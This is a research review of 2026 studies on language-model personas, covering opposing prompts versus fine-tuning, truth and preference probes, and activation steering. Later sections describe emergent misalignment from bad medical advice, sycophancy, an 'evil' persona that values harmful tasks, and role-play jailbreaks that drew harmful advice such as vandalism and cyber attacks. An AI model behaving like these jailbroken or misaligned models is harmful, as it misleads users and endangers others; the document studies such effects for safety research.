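An opposing instruction is a harder test than a rewording. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts with a benchmark called SPACE, using two opposite preferences from the Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire, "Thinking" (logic and consistency) and "Feeling" (empathy and personal values). They fine-tuned two versions of each of four small models on 12,159 pairs of answers, making the Thinking answer more likely in one version and the Feeling answer more likely in the other. They then gave each version a short prompt asking for the opposite preference.

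In one task, the model gets one result from one machine and three from another, then chooses which to play. The table shows how often each version chose the less-tested machine.

| Model | Base | Feeling-trained | Base with Thinking prompt | Feeling-trained with Thinking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.3% | 31.3% | 78.6% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | 3.4% | 49.4% | 35.6% |
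| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.0% | 40.0% | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.0% | 30.6% | 47.6% | 45.1% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the trained tendency persists. Under the same Thinking prompt, the Feeling-trained Llama 3.2 3B still chose the less-tested machine 12 points less often than the base model did. Without the prompt the gap was 43 points, so a short instruction removed most of the training's effect. The remaining gap is a problem for an operator who needs the two models to behave identically, but the result is also evidence that prompts can largely override training, at least in this case.

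This varied among the other models. For Qwen2.5 3B, the gap was 9 points without the prompt and 10 with it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap narrowed only from 18 points to 14, but on the log-odds scale it fell from 2.0 to 0.6, because the rates without the prompt (3% and 21%) differ much more in relative terms than the rates with it (36% and 49%).

How much the Thinking prompt offset Feeling training also depended on the task. In a movie-recommendation task, Feeling training raised the share of replies in which Llama 3.2 3B asked for more information by 54 percentage points over the base model, and the gap was still 46 points when both models had the Thinking prompt. In a choice between lotteries, the same training made the model choose the riskier option 15 points more often than the base model, and the prompt reduced that gap to about 1 point.

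The questionnaire alone would have been misleading about this conflict. Without a prompt, the Feeling-trained Llama 3.2 3B chose the Feeling answer on 82.6% of 46 items. The Thinking prompt lowered this to 10.9%, one item more than the base model's 8.7% under the same prompt. Although the prompt almost completely reversed the trained model's self-report, its choice of machines still differed from the base model's by 12 points.

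Liu and colleagues classify 73.9% of their 138 comparisons as "retained", meaning that the opposing prompt did not reverse the direction of the trained shift. Including cases with no shift to retain inflates the figure. For example, both Llama models always chose an earlier payment over a later one in every condition. About 26 of the 102 retained comparisons have a shift of zero, and excluding them lowers the share to 68%.

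The classification can also understate persistence, because it compares the prompted model with the unprompted base model. Llama 3.1 8B counts as reversed on the machine task because its rate under the prompt, 35.6%, is above the unprompted base model's 20.9%. But the base model reached 49.4% under the same prompt, well above 35.6%. Comparing the two models under the same prompt is a better way to measure persistence.

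Another, simpler explanation for the machine results is that Feeling training gave the models a habit of answering "B". The less-tested machine was machine A, so this habit would make the models choose it less often without any change in how they treat uncertainty. In the lottery task, Feeling training moved all four models towards option B, in Llama 3.2 3B from 58% to 91%. Liu and colleagues describe swapping the order of the options only in smaller follow-up tests. In one of these, on bargaining, the Feeling-trained version walked away more often than the Thinking-trained one in two models, by 26 and 19 points, and there was no difference in the other two. A preference for a letter can't explain the movie result either, because that task uses words as its labels.

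Loss of skill is a less likely explanation. Liu and colleagues tested the trained models on school science, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and 22 of the 24 changes in accuracy were smaller than 1.2 points. The largest was a fall of 2.25 points. These results rule out a general collapse but, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, don't establish that every skill stayed the same. The arithmetic score is particularly uncertain because the Feeling-trained Llama 3.2 3B scored 78.4% when any number in its answer could count as correct, but 13.1% when only the last number counted. The model may have kept writing after reaching the answer, but it's hard to tell without a base score under the stricter rule.

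### A native-speaker persona and the language itself

Researchers who want to know how a model behaves in Korean sometimes ask it, in English, to answer as a native Korean speaker. If this persona reproduces the effect of working in Korean, the model should give similar advice when it answers in Korean and when it answers in English with the persona. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) compared the two methods on 600 questions from a public forum about problems with family, friends, partners and colleagues. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered in 12 languages other than English, and Won and Hu translated the answers back into English. The same models also answered the original questions in English as native speakers of each language.

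In one question, a boyfriend responds to all feedback with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 answered in Korean, it suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to improve the relationship. When it answered in English as a native Korean speaker would, it suggested telling him to take responsibility.

Differences like this could be a matter of tone, so Won and Hu also had the models choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing, and redirecting the problem, for example through a mediator or a compromise. Across the study, the persona moved choices towards confrontation and away from redirection. The size of the effect varied between languages, topics and models.

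The vocabulary of the answers with the persona would have led a reader to expect gentler advice. These answers contained more words about support and belonging and had a more positive tone, but an LLM judge rated them as less attentive to the other person's feelings and less concrete.

Part of the difference may come from translation, because the models read machine-translated questions in one condition and the English originals in the other. The translations were less faithful for some languages, especially Japanese. Won and Hu did not compare either set of answers with real speakers' answers, so the study can't show which method is more realistic. A bank that serves Korean customers should still test its model on applications in Korean, since a persona is a poor substitute.

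A persona can strongly affect a model's answers without making them realistic. In a separate test against US survey data, Zhou and colleagues found that their small models got the direction of differences between human groups right only 57 to 70% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and two halves of the human sample agreed 95% of the time.

### Transfer between topics after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can create a persona that spreads from one topic to others, and the spread is sometimes quite regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic, such as medicine, and measured the same behaviour on others. They found an approximately straight line between the two rates after a transformation:

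Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained).

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Like log odds, it stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.8 (invented values), a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice on the new topic 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the rate on the new topic would be 62%.

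For each of 14 pairs of topics, a single line fitted all the models and training settings with an R² of at least 0.9. In the harder test of predicting a model left out of the fit, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo-3 had a slope of only 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

This result is compatible with the poor transfer between models that Zhou and colleagues found, because broad tendencies may well transfer even when detailed patterns don't. Mukherjee and colleagues predict the overall rate of one strong behaviour, and they still measure the new model's rate on the trained topic. Zhou and colleagues try to predict a detailed pattern across 57 attributes, most of which presumably have much weaker effects.

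The slope also depends on which layers are trained. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a shallower slope than training only the first three, in all ten pairs of topics. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and the rate was about the same on new topics as on the trained one.

These results come from changing a model's parameters, and changing a prompt may have different effects. The bank could still use the same method by writing several increasingly cautious prompts, recording the refusal rates for personal loans and mortgages under each, and checking whether the personal loan rate predicts the mortgage rate for a prompt it left out of the fit.

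### Other tasks and long conversations

A persona may also appear in one kind of task but not in another. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five older open models personas defined by mood, occupation, personality or politics, and had them answer surveys, write essays and social media posts, and chat. They scored consistency by entropy, which is 0 if every answer gets the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly spread. For Llama 3.3 70B, average entropy was 0.07 for mood, 0.23 for occupation, 0.27 for personality and 0.40 for politics.

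The political score may reflect neutral answers rather than contradictions. The scoring treated neutral answers as inconsistent, and many of the chat questions were about topics like music and free time, where a political view may never come up. Answers can also be consistent without the persona having any effect. Personas defined only by occupation scored 0.05 on mood, perhaps because the model has much the same mood by default.

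A persona may also drift, fading or changing over a long conversation. The chats in this study contain only two replies from the persona, too few to reveal drift. Liu and colleagues repeated their prompt at every turn, which would hide any fading. Mannekote and colleagues ran games of six rounds, which are also too short to settle the question. The shrinking effects in full profiles make fading plausible but don't show that it happens over a long session.

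To test for drift, the bank could insert the same borderline files at the start of a session and again after 100 others, with and without the cautious prompt. It needs the runs without the prompt because a long session can shift the model's default too. Suppose approvals rise from 35% to 44% with the prompt and from 62% to 70% without it. The model has become more lenient in both conditions, but the prompt has almost the same effect as before, since the contrast in log-odds has only gone from 1.11 to 1.09. From the runs with the prompt alone, the bank could wrongly conclude that the prompt was wearing off.

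## What probes of a model's internal activations show

The tests so far compare a model's inputs with its outputs. They can show that the bank's cautious prompt cut approvals, but not whether the model now represents the applicants as more likely to default or represents the same risk and applies a stricter limit. The difference matters to the bank because an inflated estimate of risk could also distort the interest rates the model suggests.

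A probe is a simple classifier or regression used to look for such differences in the model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the method to the diagnostic question of what information a linear formula can decode from a model whose parameters stay fixed. Because probes need access to activations, most outside researchers use open models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

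### Training, reading and calibrating a probe

A model processes text in a stack of layers, and after each layer it has one vector for every token. In Gemma 3 27B, this vector contains 5,376 numbers. To build a truth probe, researchers run statements with known labels through the model and record the vector h at one layer and one token. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that the score

s = w · h + b

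comes out high for true statements and low for false ones. In logistic regression, the usual method, the estimated probability that a statement is true is 1/(1 + e^−s). The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and a statement's score is its position along that direction.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained truth probes on 800 true and 800 false statements. To score a new statement, they put it in the user's turn of a chat and read the activations at its last token, before the model began to answer.

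Raw scores are hard to compare, because chat formatting shifts all of them and every newly trained probe has its own scale. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore calibrate them:

z = (s − average s of false statements) / (average s of true statements − average s of false statements).

The calibrated score, z, is about 0 for a typical false statement and about 1 for a typical true one. Suppose the raw scores of false statements average −2, those of true statements average 6, and a claim about the aether scores 0. The claim is 2 points above the false average, and the two averages are 8 points apart, so its calibrated score is 2/8, or 0.25. If fine-tuning changes the averages to −1 and 5 and the claim's raw score to 1, its calibrated score becomes 2/6, or 0.33. The lift is the difference between the two calibrated scores, 0.08.

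### What a high accuracy can hide

If most of the false statements in the training set were about medicine and most of the true ones about geography, a probe could score well by detecting medicine. Probes can fail on new datasets because they have learned correlations like this one (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026, *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*). The remedy is to leave a whole topic out of training and test the probe on it.

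In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for a model's preferences between tasks. On Gemma 3 27B, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured preferences at 0.867 for new tasks on familiar topics and 0.834 for topics left out of training. They then removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained another probe on what remained. The new probe did almost as well on familiar topics but much worse on new ones. Evidently, a probe can easily do well on familiar topics by using clues that don't generalise.

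A probe can also succeed just by detecting words in the prompt. If files that mention bankruptcy usually end in refusal, a probe that predicts refusals may only be detecting that word. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares its probes with a classifier that sees only the frequencies of words in the text. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the probes beat this baseline only modestly, so they gave little evidence that the model had already decided. After the reasoning, they beat it by a wide margin. *Represented but misread* (2026) adds baselines for features such as text length and punctuation. It also repeats the training with shuffled labels, on which a sound procedure should do no better than chance.

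Researchers also have to choose which layer to probe, and picking the one that does best on the test data makes a probe look better than it is. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their basic probe on plain text but applied it to statements inside a chat. On Llama 3.3 70B, it still ranked true statements above false ones at layer 56, with an AUC of 0.92, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Some of their results come from layer 30 and deserve less confidence.

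Fine-tuning can also rotate the direction that separates true from false. The cosine between the old and new directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For Llama 3.3 70B, Sturgeon and colleagues report a cosine of about 0.97 after fine-tuning on a persona, an angle of roughly 14 degrees. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, it was 0.58, or 55 degrees, so a probe with the old weights would register only 58% of a movement along the new direction. They therefore retrained the probe on each fine-tuned model, but used the original probe for prompts, which don't change the model's parameters. A retrained probe may pick up some peculiarity of the new model, so it's safer to report results from both probes.

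### Fifteen historical characters

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether a model playing a character, such as Charles Darwin in 1882, represents that character's mistaken beliefs as true. They used 15 personas, of which ten were historical figures, including Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they had a language model write 120 false claims that the character would probably have believed, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light. They paired these with 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Because both sets are false, a probe that tracks only modern truth should score them alike.

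Given a system prompt describing the character, Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about its name, birthplace, era, occupation and the most important person in its life. An LLM judge, the usual measure of whether such a prompt works, rated every answer as in character. But the falsehoods the character would have believed did not move into the true region, and their scores stayed close to those of the falsehoods the character would have rejected.

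The prompt did have a selective effect, however. It lowered scores less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for those the character would have rejected. At layer 30, the average score fell by 0.91 for the first group and 1.88 for the second. At layer 56, where the probe is more reliable, the gap between the two falls was 0.86, and scores for the rejected falsehoods fell further for all 15 personas. Scores fell for every kind of statement the paper reports, including simple facts that are true in any era, so the general fall probably has more to do with the added prompt text than with the facts.

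The 0.86 is in raw score units, so it does not mean that these claims moved 86% of the way from false to true. For Qwen 3 8B, the gap on the calibrated scale was only 0.033 and was positive for 9 of the 15 personas.

Part of this shielding may depend little on the particular character. In a related experiment, Sturgeon and colleagues replaced the description in the prompt with 32 biographical facts. On Llama, the gap was 0.88 with the right character's facts, 0.67 with facts about the other characters, and about 0.35 with encyclopedia-style facts. Any historical biography therefore seems to produce most of the effect on Llama, but on Qwen only the matching facts produced a positive gap.

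The effect was also one-sided. If the model had adopted Darwin's worldview, probe scores for modern truths that he would have rejected should have fallen relative to scores for truths he would have accepted. The prompts produced no significant difference of this kind, though the two sets of truths were not closely matched by topic. The shielding looks more like a weak association between the character and certain claims than a change in what the model represents as true.

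### Whether the model stands by the claim

Probe scores are easier to interpret alongside behaviour. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring what it calls belief depth by testing whether a model uses an implanted claim in related tasks, keeps to it under challenge, and represents it internally as it represents genuine knowledge. If the claim is that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers might ask the model to write code for a smart oven, or have a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

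In experiments on Llama 3.3 70B, system prompts designed to be as convincing as possible got the model to use false claims in its work, but the model often abandoned those claims in debate. After fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated a claim as fact, the model held to the claim much more firmly, unless it contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

Sturgeon and colleagues adapted the behavioural tests. They inserted a false claim into the conversation as though the model had made it, then replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. They compared three kinds of fine-tuning:

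- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 questions with answers in the character's voice.
- Character training started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trained the model to prefer answers that follow the description over its own out-of-character answers, then to describe itself as the character.
- Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Here the bad examples were harmful medical advice, after which 6% of Llama's answers to open-ended questions counted as misaligned, up from 0%.

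All the results in the table are for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Probe result | Defends the false claim | Reasons from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe results measure different things. The figure for persona fine-tuning is the average lift of the character's false beliefs, while the figure for emergent misalignment is the lift of claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. The figure for character training is the gap between falsehoods the character would have believed and those it would have rejected, measured at the doubtful layer 30. At layer 56, that gap was 0.201 for character training and −0.029 for persona fine-tuning, so the order of those two is the same there.

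The size of the character-training effect is less certain because it depends heavily on how the probe is calibrated. The layer-56 gap shrinks to 0.04 with the original probe in place of the retrained one. It grows to 0.39 when the probe keeps its original direction but the points for 0 and 1 come from the trained model. The shift has the same sign each time.

Persona fine-tuning scored low on defence of false beliefs, even though the model answered the identity questions in character 98.4% of the time. The model often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character. It defended 64.9% of the true claims that the character would have accepted, so it was not giving way to every challenge. The two prompt-based methods scored even lower on defence of false beliefs.

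For emergent misalignment, the probe and the behaviour agree less well. The model defended false claims at high rates on every topic, including ordinary facts, where the lift was only 0.01. A model can evidently defend a claim without representing it as true. A general tendency to defend its own statements doesn't fully explain this, because the model defended only 35% of the true statements it had made.

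The amount of training does not seem to explain the difference. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama to play the mathematician Ada Lovelace on 7,049 examples, the same number they used for the medical advice. The lift was 0.17 for Lovelace and 0.44 for emergent misalignment, and the models defended 3.3% and 45.8% of their false claims, respectively. But the lift for emergent misalignment was 0.28 in the main experiment, which used the same number of examples, so a difference of about 0.1 between lifts is probably weak evidence.

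### Prompts that do move readings of truth

Other studies have found much larger effects from prompts. When Slocum and colleagues used system prompts to implant false claims, an ordinary truth probe mostly classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false, except when the falsehood was among the most blatant. A stricter probe, which they trained on a smaller Llama model to catch implanted falsehoods, still distinguished most of the implanted claims from genuine knowledge.

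Slocum and colleagues used the same 70-billion-parameter model as Sturgeon and colleagues, but very different prompts. For each false claim, Slocum and colleagues wrote 20 prompts arguing for it and kept the most effective one. The Darwin prompt, by contrast, describes a careful Victorian naturalist and never mentions the aether. A model may well represent a claim differently after reading an argument for it than after reading about a person who believed it.

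A conversation can have a similar effect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed scripted role-plays to Gemma 3 27B as though the model had taken part in them. In one, the chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. They then added yes-or-no questions, each answered both ways, and read a factuality probe at the word "Yes" or "No". The readings stayed roughly the same for basic science questions, but for questions about chakras the probe came to score false answers as more factual than true ones. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero.

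In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the probe readings switched back and forth as the model took each side. They changed much less after a science-fiction story with similarly strange content. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was adapting to a role rather than revising its knowledge.

They also show how a truth probe can track something other than truth. Their first probe reversed completely when the prompt included an "opposite day" instruction to give wrong answers, which suggests that it was tracking the answer the model was supposed to give. They retrained it with opposite-day examples so that it would ignore this instruction, but the role-play reversals remained. The opposite-day confusion therefore doesn't explain those reversals, though the retrained probe could still be tracking a subtler sense of what the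 current speaker should say.

Political personas also seem to affect how a model represents contested claims. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained truth probes on Llama 3.1 8B using uncontroversial statements and no persona. When they then told the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, the probes gave politically slanted readings of statements about subjects such as climate change and election integrity. The personas had changed how concepts related to each other. Without a persona, a word's position between "liberal" and "conservative" had almost no relation to its position between "good" and "bad" (r = 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" (r = 0.75), and under the conservative persona, words nearer "conservative" were nearer "good" (r = 0.79).

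A model's internal representation of settled facts appears to change little when it plays a role, but its representation of claims that are contested, or that the prompt itself asserts, can change a lot. Whether the bank's applicant will default is more a judgement than a settled fact, so the evidence from Darwin and the aether is a poor guide to whether a cautious prompt changes how the model represents risk.

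### A probe for preferences

Gilg and colleagues looked for a representation of what a model prefers instead of what is true. They repeatedly gave the model two tasks, such as a maths problem and a short story, and let it choose which to do. From these choices they estimated a utility μ for each task, so that the probability of choosing task i over task j is approximately

Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ)/σ).

Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ is the amount of randomness in the comparison. If two utilities differ by one σ, the model chooses the task with the higher utility 84% of the time. A linear probe trained to predict each task's utility from the activations at the end of the user's message reached a correlation of 0.867 on Gemma, so it accounts for about three quarters of the variation in utility. A text-only baseline, trained on vectors from a separate embedding model, did worse.

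Gilg and colleagues tested whether the probe's readings change with the persona. They took 500 harmful requests and a harmless version of each on the same topic, added an answer that fulfilled each request, and read the probe at the end of that answer. With no persona, the harmful versions scored 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones. With a persona called Damien Kross, whose prompt describes a love of cruelty and a disgust for constructive tasks, the harmful versions scored 1.15 points higher. On the same conversations, the text-only baseline gave the harmful versions lower scores in both cases, by 3.23 points without the persona and 1.01 points with it.

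The baseline still moved by 2.2 points, compared with 5.7 for the probe, so the words of the prompt alone may account for a good part of the shift. The reversal also appeared only on Gemma and only at the end of the answer. At the end of the user's message on both models, and at the end of the answer on Qwen 3.5 122B, the difference between harmful and harmless tasks shrank towards zero without crossing it.

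Smaller edits to the prompt give better evidence that the probe follows preferences. Gilg and colleagues changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, for example from finding talks on AI fascinating to finding them painfully dull, and compared how much the probe's score changed for 50 tasks. The task that matched the edited interest showed the largest change in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Other prompts combined competing tastes, such as a love of cheese and a dislike of maths. With these prompts, the scores of tasks like a maths problem about cheese shifted in line with the model's choices (r of about 0.88).

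A probe trained on the ordinary Assistant also predicted other personas' preferences to some extent. The evil persona's preferences correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146, so a probe that only reproduced the Assistant's preferences should have predicted them badly. But the probe's predictions from activations recorded under the evil persona correlated with that persona's preferences at +0.243. Across seven personas, including the Assistant, a probe trained on any one persona predicted every other persona's preferences better than the similarity between the two sets of preferences would suggest.

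Even so, a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only 6% of the variation. When a probe trained on one persona was used to predict the preferences of another, with the Assistant excluded, its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the first persona's preferences and at only 0.43 with the second's. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average correlation on new personas from 0.49 to 0.71. The bank should therefore train each probe on several differently worded prompts.

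Probes from an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B also worked on 11 versions fine-tuned to have personas. But probes did not transfer between the ordinary Qwen 3.5 122B and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic. The correlations were −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other.

### Whether the two findings conflict

In the study of historical characters, prompts left the representation of truth mostly unchanged, while in the study of preferences, a prompt reversed the model's apparent valuation of harmful tasks. These results are compatible because a persona prompt may change what a model represents as preferable without changing what it represents as true. Similarly, a cautious lender may approve fewer loans than a bold one even when they agree on every applicant's chance of default.

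The contrast between truth and preference could partly be a contrast between models, since it relies on comparing studies that differ in several ways. Sturgeon and colleagues studied Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, while the reversal of preferences appeared in Gemma 3 27B. Lampinen and colleagues found that role-play can also reverse readings of truth in the same Gemma model.

The prompts also differ in that the Damien Kross prompt lists what the character enjoys and hates, while the historical prompts do not list the character's false beliefs. Instructing the model to be certain that the aether exists might have shifted the truth probe's output much further, as the implanted claims in *Believe It or Not* did.

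The results may also depend on where researchers read the activations. Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a statement in the user's turn, where the preference probe's scores for harmful and harmless tasks did not reverse on either model. They got similar results with the statement in the model's own turn, which makes position a less likely explanation for their side of the contrast. But Kozlowski and colleagues found that persona effects were only about half as large when they averaged activations over the conversation instead of using the last token before the answer. Reading only the last token may therefore exaggerate how much a persona changes.

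Both kinds of probe may partly track the text that should come next, and this alternative explanation is the hardest to rule out. The preference probe separates true from false statements on Gemma by 1.9 standard deviations, although Gilg and colleagues trained it only on choices between tasks. With a prompt describing a compulsive liar, the difference became −1.84. This could mean that the model "prefers" truth by default and falsehood when it plays a liar, or that the probe detects which statements fit the speaker. The text-only baseline also reversed when a prompt told the model to lie, so some of these reversals can be explained without a hidden preference.

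Expected text explains the results for the historical characters less well. A model playing Darwin will assert Darwin's mistaken beliefs, so a probe that tracked only what the character would say should have scored those claims as true. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a separate probe to distinguish falsehoods the character would believe from those the character would reject. It was 95.2% accurate, but its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's (cosine −0.003). The separation between truth and preference seems plausible for settled facts but unproven for more debatable claims.

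A direct test would train both probes on one model and read them at the same tokens under the same personas. With an open model, the bank could train one probe on past files to predict default and another on the model's own choices between files. It would then compare both probes' readings with and without the cautious prompt, using several wordings of each version. If approvals fell but the default readings moved no more than they do when the prompt is merely reworded, the cautious prompt would probably have changed the model's tolerance for risk rather than its estimate of the risk.

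### Why a probe cannot show what causes a choice

A successful probe would show only that the activations contain information related to the decision. The words in a loan file affect both the activations and the decision, so the two can be closely correlated without one causing the other. A probe might recover an applicant's postcode perfectly from the activations of a model that never uses postcodes to decide.

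Activations that a probe reads after an answer has been written also can't have caused that answer. Gilg and colleagues found their reversal at the end of an answer that they had written into the conversation, and Lampinen and colleagues took their readings at an answer that was already there.

High accuracy doesn't show that a model uses the direction a probe finds, either. The preference probe was more accurate on Qwen 3.5 122B than on Gemma, yet adding its direction to Qwen's activations barely changed the model's choices. Several directions in Gemma predict preferences on familiar topics about equally well, and accuracy alone can't identify which of them, if any, the model uses. To find out whether a representation drives a choice, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the choice changes.

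## Whether altering internal activations changes choices or only tone

Researchers who can read a model's activations can usually change them too. In activation steering, they add a chosen vector to the activations while the model writes its answer. The prompt stays the same, so if the answers differ by more than sampling noise, the added vector must have caused the difference.

### Building and adding a steering vector

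Chen and colleagues introduced "persona vectors", a widely used method, in 2025. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) follows that method in these steps.

1. Write some prompts that call for a trait and others that call for its absence, and have the model answer the same everyday questions under both. An LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers keep the answers that came out as intended.
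2. Record the activations at one layer, average them over the tokens of each set of answers, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector v.
3. While the model writes a new answer, replace each activation a at that layer with a + βv. The number β sets the strength, and a negative β pushes away from the trait.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and cautious answers averaged (3, 1) while bold ones averaged (1, 2). Subtracting the bold average from the cautious one gives v = (2, −1), and adding v with β = 2 changes an activation of (1, 1) to (5, −1). The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of answers share, such as the topics of the questions, but keeps every difference between them. If the cautious answers are also longer, v will partly represent length.

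Adding almost any large vector disturbs a model, so experimenters need to repeat the test with a random vector of the same size.

Chen and colleagues used these vectors to detect and control sycophancy, hallucination and "evil", and found that pushing towards a trait generally works better than pushing away from it. Their judge agreed well with human raters on those three traits. But a trait score reflects both what an answer recommends and how it sounds, so the score alone can't show that a decision changed.

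### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used similar averages to map many characters. Three open models played 275 roles, ranging from consultant to leviathan, with five system prompts per role and 240 questions. The axis is a model's average activation when it answers in its default persona, minus its average across all the roles. It closely matches the direction along which the roles differ most.

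When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to act as a debugger and asked its name, it answered "Qwen". When they also steered it away from the Assistant end of the axis, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. This example shows only a change in how the model describes itself, which is a poor guide to how it acts.

Their tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers, are more informative. The jailbreaks assigned the model a character likely to comply. The models gave harmful answers to 65.3 to 88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same questions without a character. Steering towards the Assistant end significantly reduced the harmful answers. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B played an eco-extremist and suggested vandalism and cyber attacks against a business. Steering changed its advice as well as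 its tone, and it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead.

The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default but gives less information about which role it has adopted. The "angel" and "demon" roles lie at similar distances from the Assistant, yet the demon role leads to more harmful answers. A cautious lender and a reckless one could likewise share a position on the axis.

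### Words and money in the same games

In a money game, the decision is a number, so researchers can score it separately from the language around it. Sun and Zhang (2026) did this in *Persona Vectors in Games* with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. They built an altruism vector from answers to 50 moral dilemmas, such as whether to help a coworker, and added it at layer 20 of 28. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer for altruism from 0 to 100 and separately extracted the amount of money.

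In the Dictator Game, the model has $100 and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with steering at β = 3, so steering can change a decision substantially. The wording also changed, with "kind" rising from 0.02 to 1.1 appearances per answer and "utility" falling from 0.2 to 0.02.

The gap between words and money was wider in the Apology Game, where the model has cost the other player $100 and chooses how much to pay in compensation. Between β = 0 and β = 5, the altruism rating tripled while the offer rose by only 50%. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the rating is on a scale from 0 to 100 and the offer is in dollars, so a judge could reasonably triple its rating for an offer that is 50% larger.

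The Trust Game avoids this problem because the two measures moved in opposite directions. As in the earlier version, the model decides how much money to send a partner, but this partner has betrayed it before. As Sun and Zhang increased the strength of a forgiveness vector, the judge rated the answers as more forgiving, but the model's choices became less forgiving. At high strength, the model wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and tended to send a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, its answers were more likely to express sympathy for the partner and focus on what the model could gain by investing. The same split between words and choices appeared in a game about costly punishment and another about choosing a partner.

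An LLM judge that rates a trait reads the whole answer, most of which may be justification. In the pirate example, the judge misread decisions because of the voice. In the Trust Game, the judge may have rated the language accurately, but that rating doesn't measure what the model did with the money. The bank should therefore have its judge extract only the decision, instead of rating how cautious an assessment is. It should also use one judge to build its vector and another to score the results. GPT-4.1-mini chose the answers used to build Sun and Zhang's vectors, so the vectors may partly encode whatever that judge rates highly.

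Steering the model away from altruism had less consistent effects. Offers fell slightly as β decreased to −2, but at more negative values they rose in the Dictator Game and in the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can reject the split. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may have a different direction from altruism. The strong vector may also simply have disrupted the model, since the model's stated reasoning sometimes didn't match its choice at the extremes, and its answers occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

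Sun and Zhang also built vectors for what the model predicts other players will do. These vectors changed its predictions of other players' generosity more than the vector for its own altruism did. The bank's model may likewise have partly separate representations of an applicant's risk and its own tolerance for risk, so the bank could try to steer each separately.

### Vectors from descriptions and vectors from choices

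Whether steering changes decisions seems to depend heavily on what goes into the vector. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* compared nine ways of building a risk vector in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered two questionnaires and played two games, the card game described earlier and one in which each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it. An effect counted only if it went in the intended direction and was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors. The table shows how many combinations of method, model and test met this standard.

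| Source of the vector | Self-report changed | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking character or personality | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |
| The model's own choices in the task | Weakly and inconsistently | 16 of 16 |

One of the description-based methods, which followed the persona-vector procedure, could make a model describe itself as a risk-taker without making it turn over more cards in a card game. The altruism vector, however, did change how much money the model gave. This is plausibly because Sun and Zhang built their vector from answers to dilemmas about giving and helping, which are much closer to the Dictator Game than a description of a daring person is to the card game.

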